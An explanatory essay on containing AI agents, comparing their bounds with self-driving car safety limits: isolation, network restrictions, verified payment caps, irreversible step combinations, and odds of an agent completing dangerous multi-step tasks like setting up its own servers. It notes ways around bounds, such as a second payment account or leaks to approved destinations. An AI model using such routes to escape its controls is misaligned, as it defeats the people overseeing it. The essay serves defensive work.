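Isolation means running the agent on a copy of the system with no connection to the live one. The agent can then delete everything in the copy without affecting a customer. But its work has to be transferred out of the copy to be useful, and that transfer can include a harmful change. The separation can also be incomplete, as PocketOS discovered.

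A restricted network limits where an agent can leak data by allowing connections only to approved destinations, but it doesn't control what the agent sends to them. An agent allowed to post on a public support forum could still publish a customer's address there.

Formal verification is more useful for these bounds than for the agent itself. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never make a harmful payment, but existing methods can verify a short program that adds up payments and refuses any that would take the total over the cap. The proof would be conditional, like the proofs about cars. It would show that the total stays within $1,000 if every payment goes through that program.

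That condition is the main remaining difference from driving. A child can run only so fast, whichever way they reach the road, but an agent with a second payment account can avoid the cap completely. The claim that software has no bounds is therefore true only of unconfined agents. However, someone has to find every route around an artificial bound and keep checking for new ones.

### Steps that are reversible only separately

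Suppose an agent wants to free disk space. It can delete either a customer database or its backup and reverse the deletion by copying the one that remains. If it deletes both, it can't recover the data.

A system that relies on a fixed list of reversible tools would approve both deletions. One that checks the current state before each action, as POLAR does, should catch the second, because the backup no longer exists. Other combinations are harder to catch. An agent might copy a salary list into an empty folder and, a week later, open the folder to outside contractors. Each step is reversible on its own, but together they disclose the salaries as soon as one contractor reads the list. To prevent this, the system has to track what is in the folder and check who will be able to read it.

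An agent can also make more reversible mistakes than anyone has time to reverse. Suppose it wrongly merges 10,000 customer records, and a person needs five minutes to separate each one using an archive that lasts 30 days. Someone working eight hours a day could repair 96 records a day, or about 2,000 in the 21 working days before the archive expires. The other 8,000 would stay merged, even though any one of them could have been repaired in time.

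A limit on the whole sequence would work like the contingency planner for cars. Before each action, the system would check that the company could still reverse everything the agent had done since the last approved checkpoint, with the people, permissions and time available. This would require:

- a record of every action since the checkpoint, including those by other agents and in earlier sessions
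- a list of what each undo depends on, such as a backup or a password
- protection that stops the agent from changing anything on that list
- running totals for money, recipients and repair time

At a checkpoint, a person would confirm the results, and the count would start again. The system could still miss dependencies outside its records.

Having to start again after a failure also affects the risk of deliberate harm. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues studied agents that can keep trying to complete a dangerous task with several steps, such as setting up their own servers. The chance of success depends heavily on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose a task has four steps, each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of success, and the agent can make 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps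 its progress, the chance is 1.8%.

The same test results can therefore support very different limits. In their example, testers try each of four steps ten times and the agent always fails. At 97.5% confidence, the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but for only up to 10 if they do not. To use the higher limit, a company can wipe an agent's files and credentials after each failed task so that it can't build on earlier progress. The calculation assumes that success rates in deployment are no higher than in the tests, which the tests cannot confirm.

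### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence about hidden pedestrians would be a record of how they emerge. Cameras mounted above a street can film both sides of a parked van, so they could record where each person started, how fast they moved and whether they looked first. They would also avoid the measurement errors that come with recording from a moving car. A few thousand cases, including many children, would show how often people exceed an assumed top speed for pedestrians, such as 2 m/s. Regulators could then choose a speed knowing roughly how many children it would leave unprotected.

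Companies could also log each time an assumption fails in use. They already record some of this. Nyberg and colleagues cite Apple's 2023 report to California's regulator, which listed 11 times a safety driver had to take over because something obstructed the test car's view. A useful log would also include the number of obstructed views the car handled without help.

Investigators could study serious AI agent incidents whose cause the developer had not listed and check whether a limit set beforehand kept the loss below its stated maximum. If the limits held in all of 300 independent incidents, their failure rate would probably be below 1%. The sample would have to include incidents that companies would rather not publish. Hired attackers should test the same limits separately, since accidents are weak evidence of what a determined person could get past.

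Combined steps are the easiest to test. Researchers could let an agent work in a full copy of a company's systems, approve only actions that are reversible on their own, and try to restore the original state after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. If recovery works as often after 1,000 steps as after 10, checking each action separately may be enough. If it works much less often, the company needs a limit on the whole sequence.
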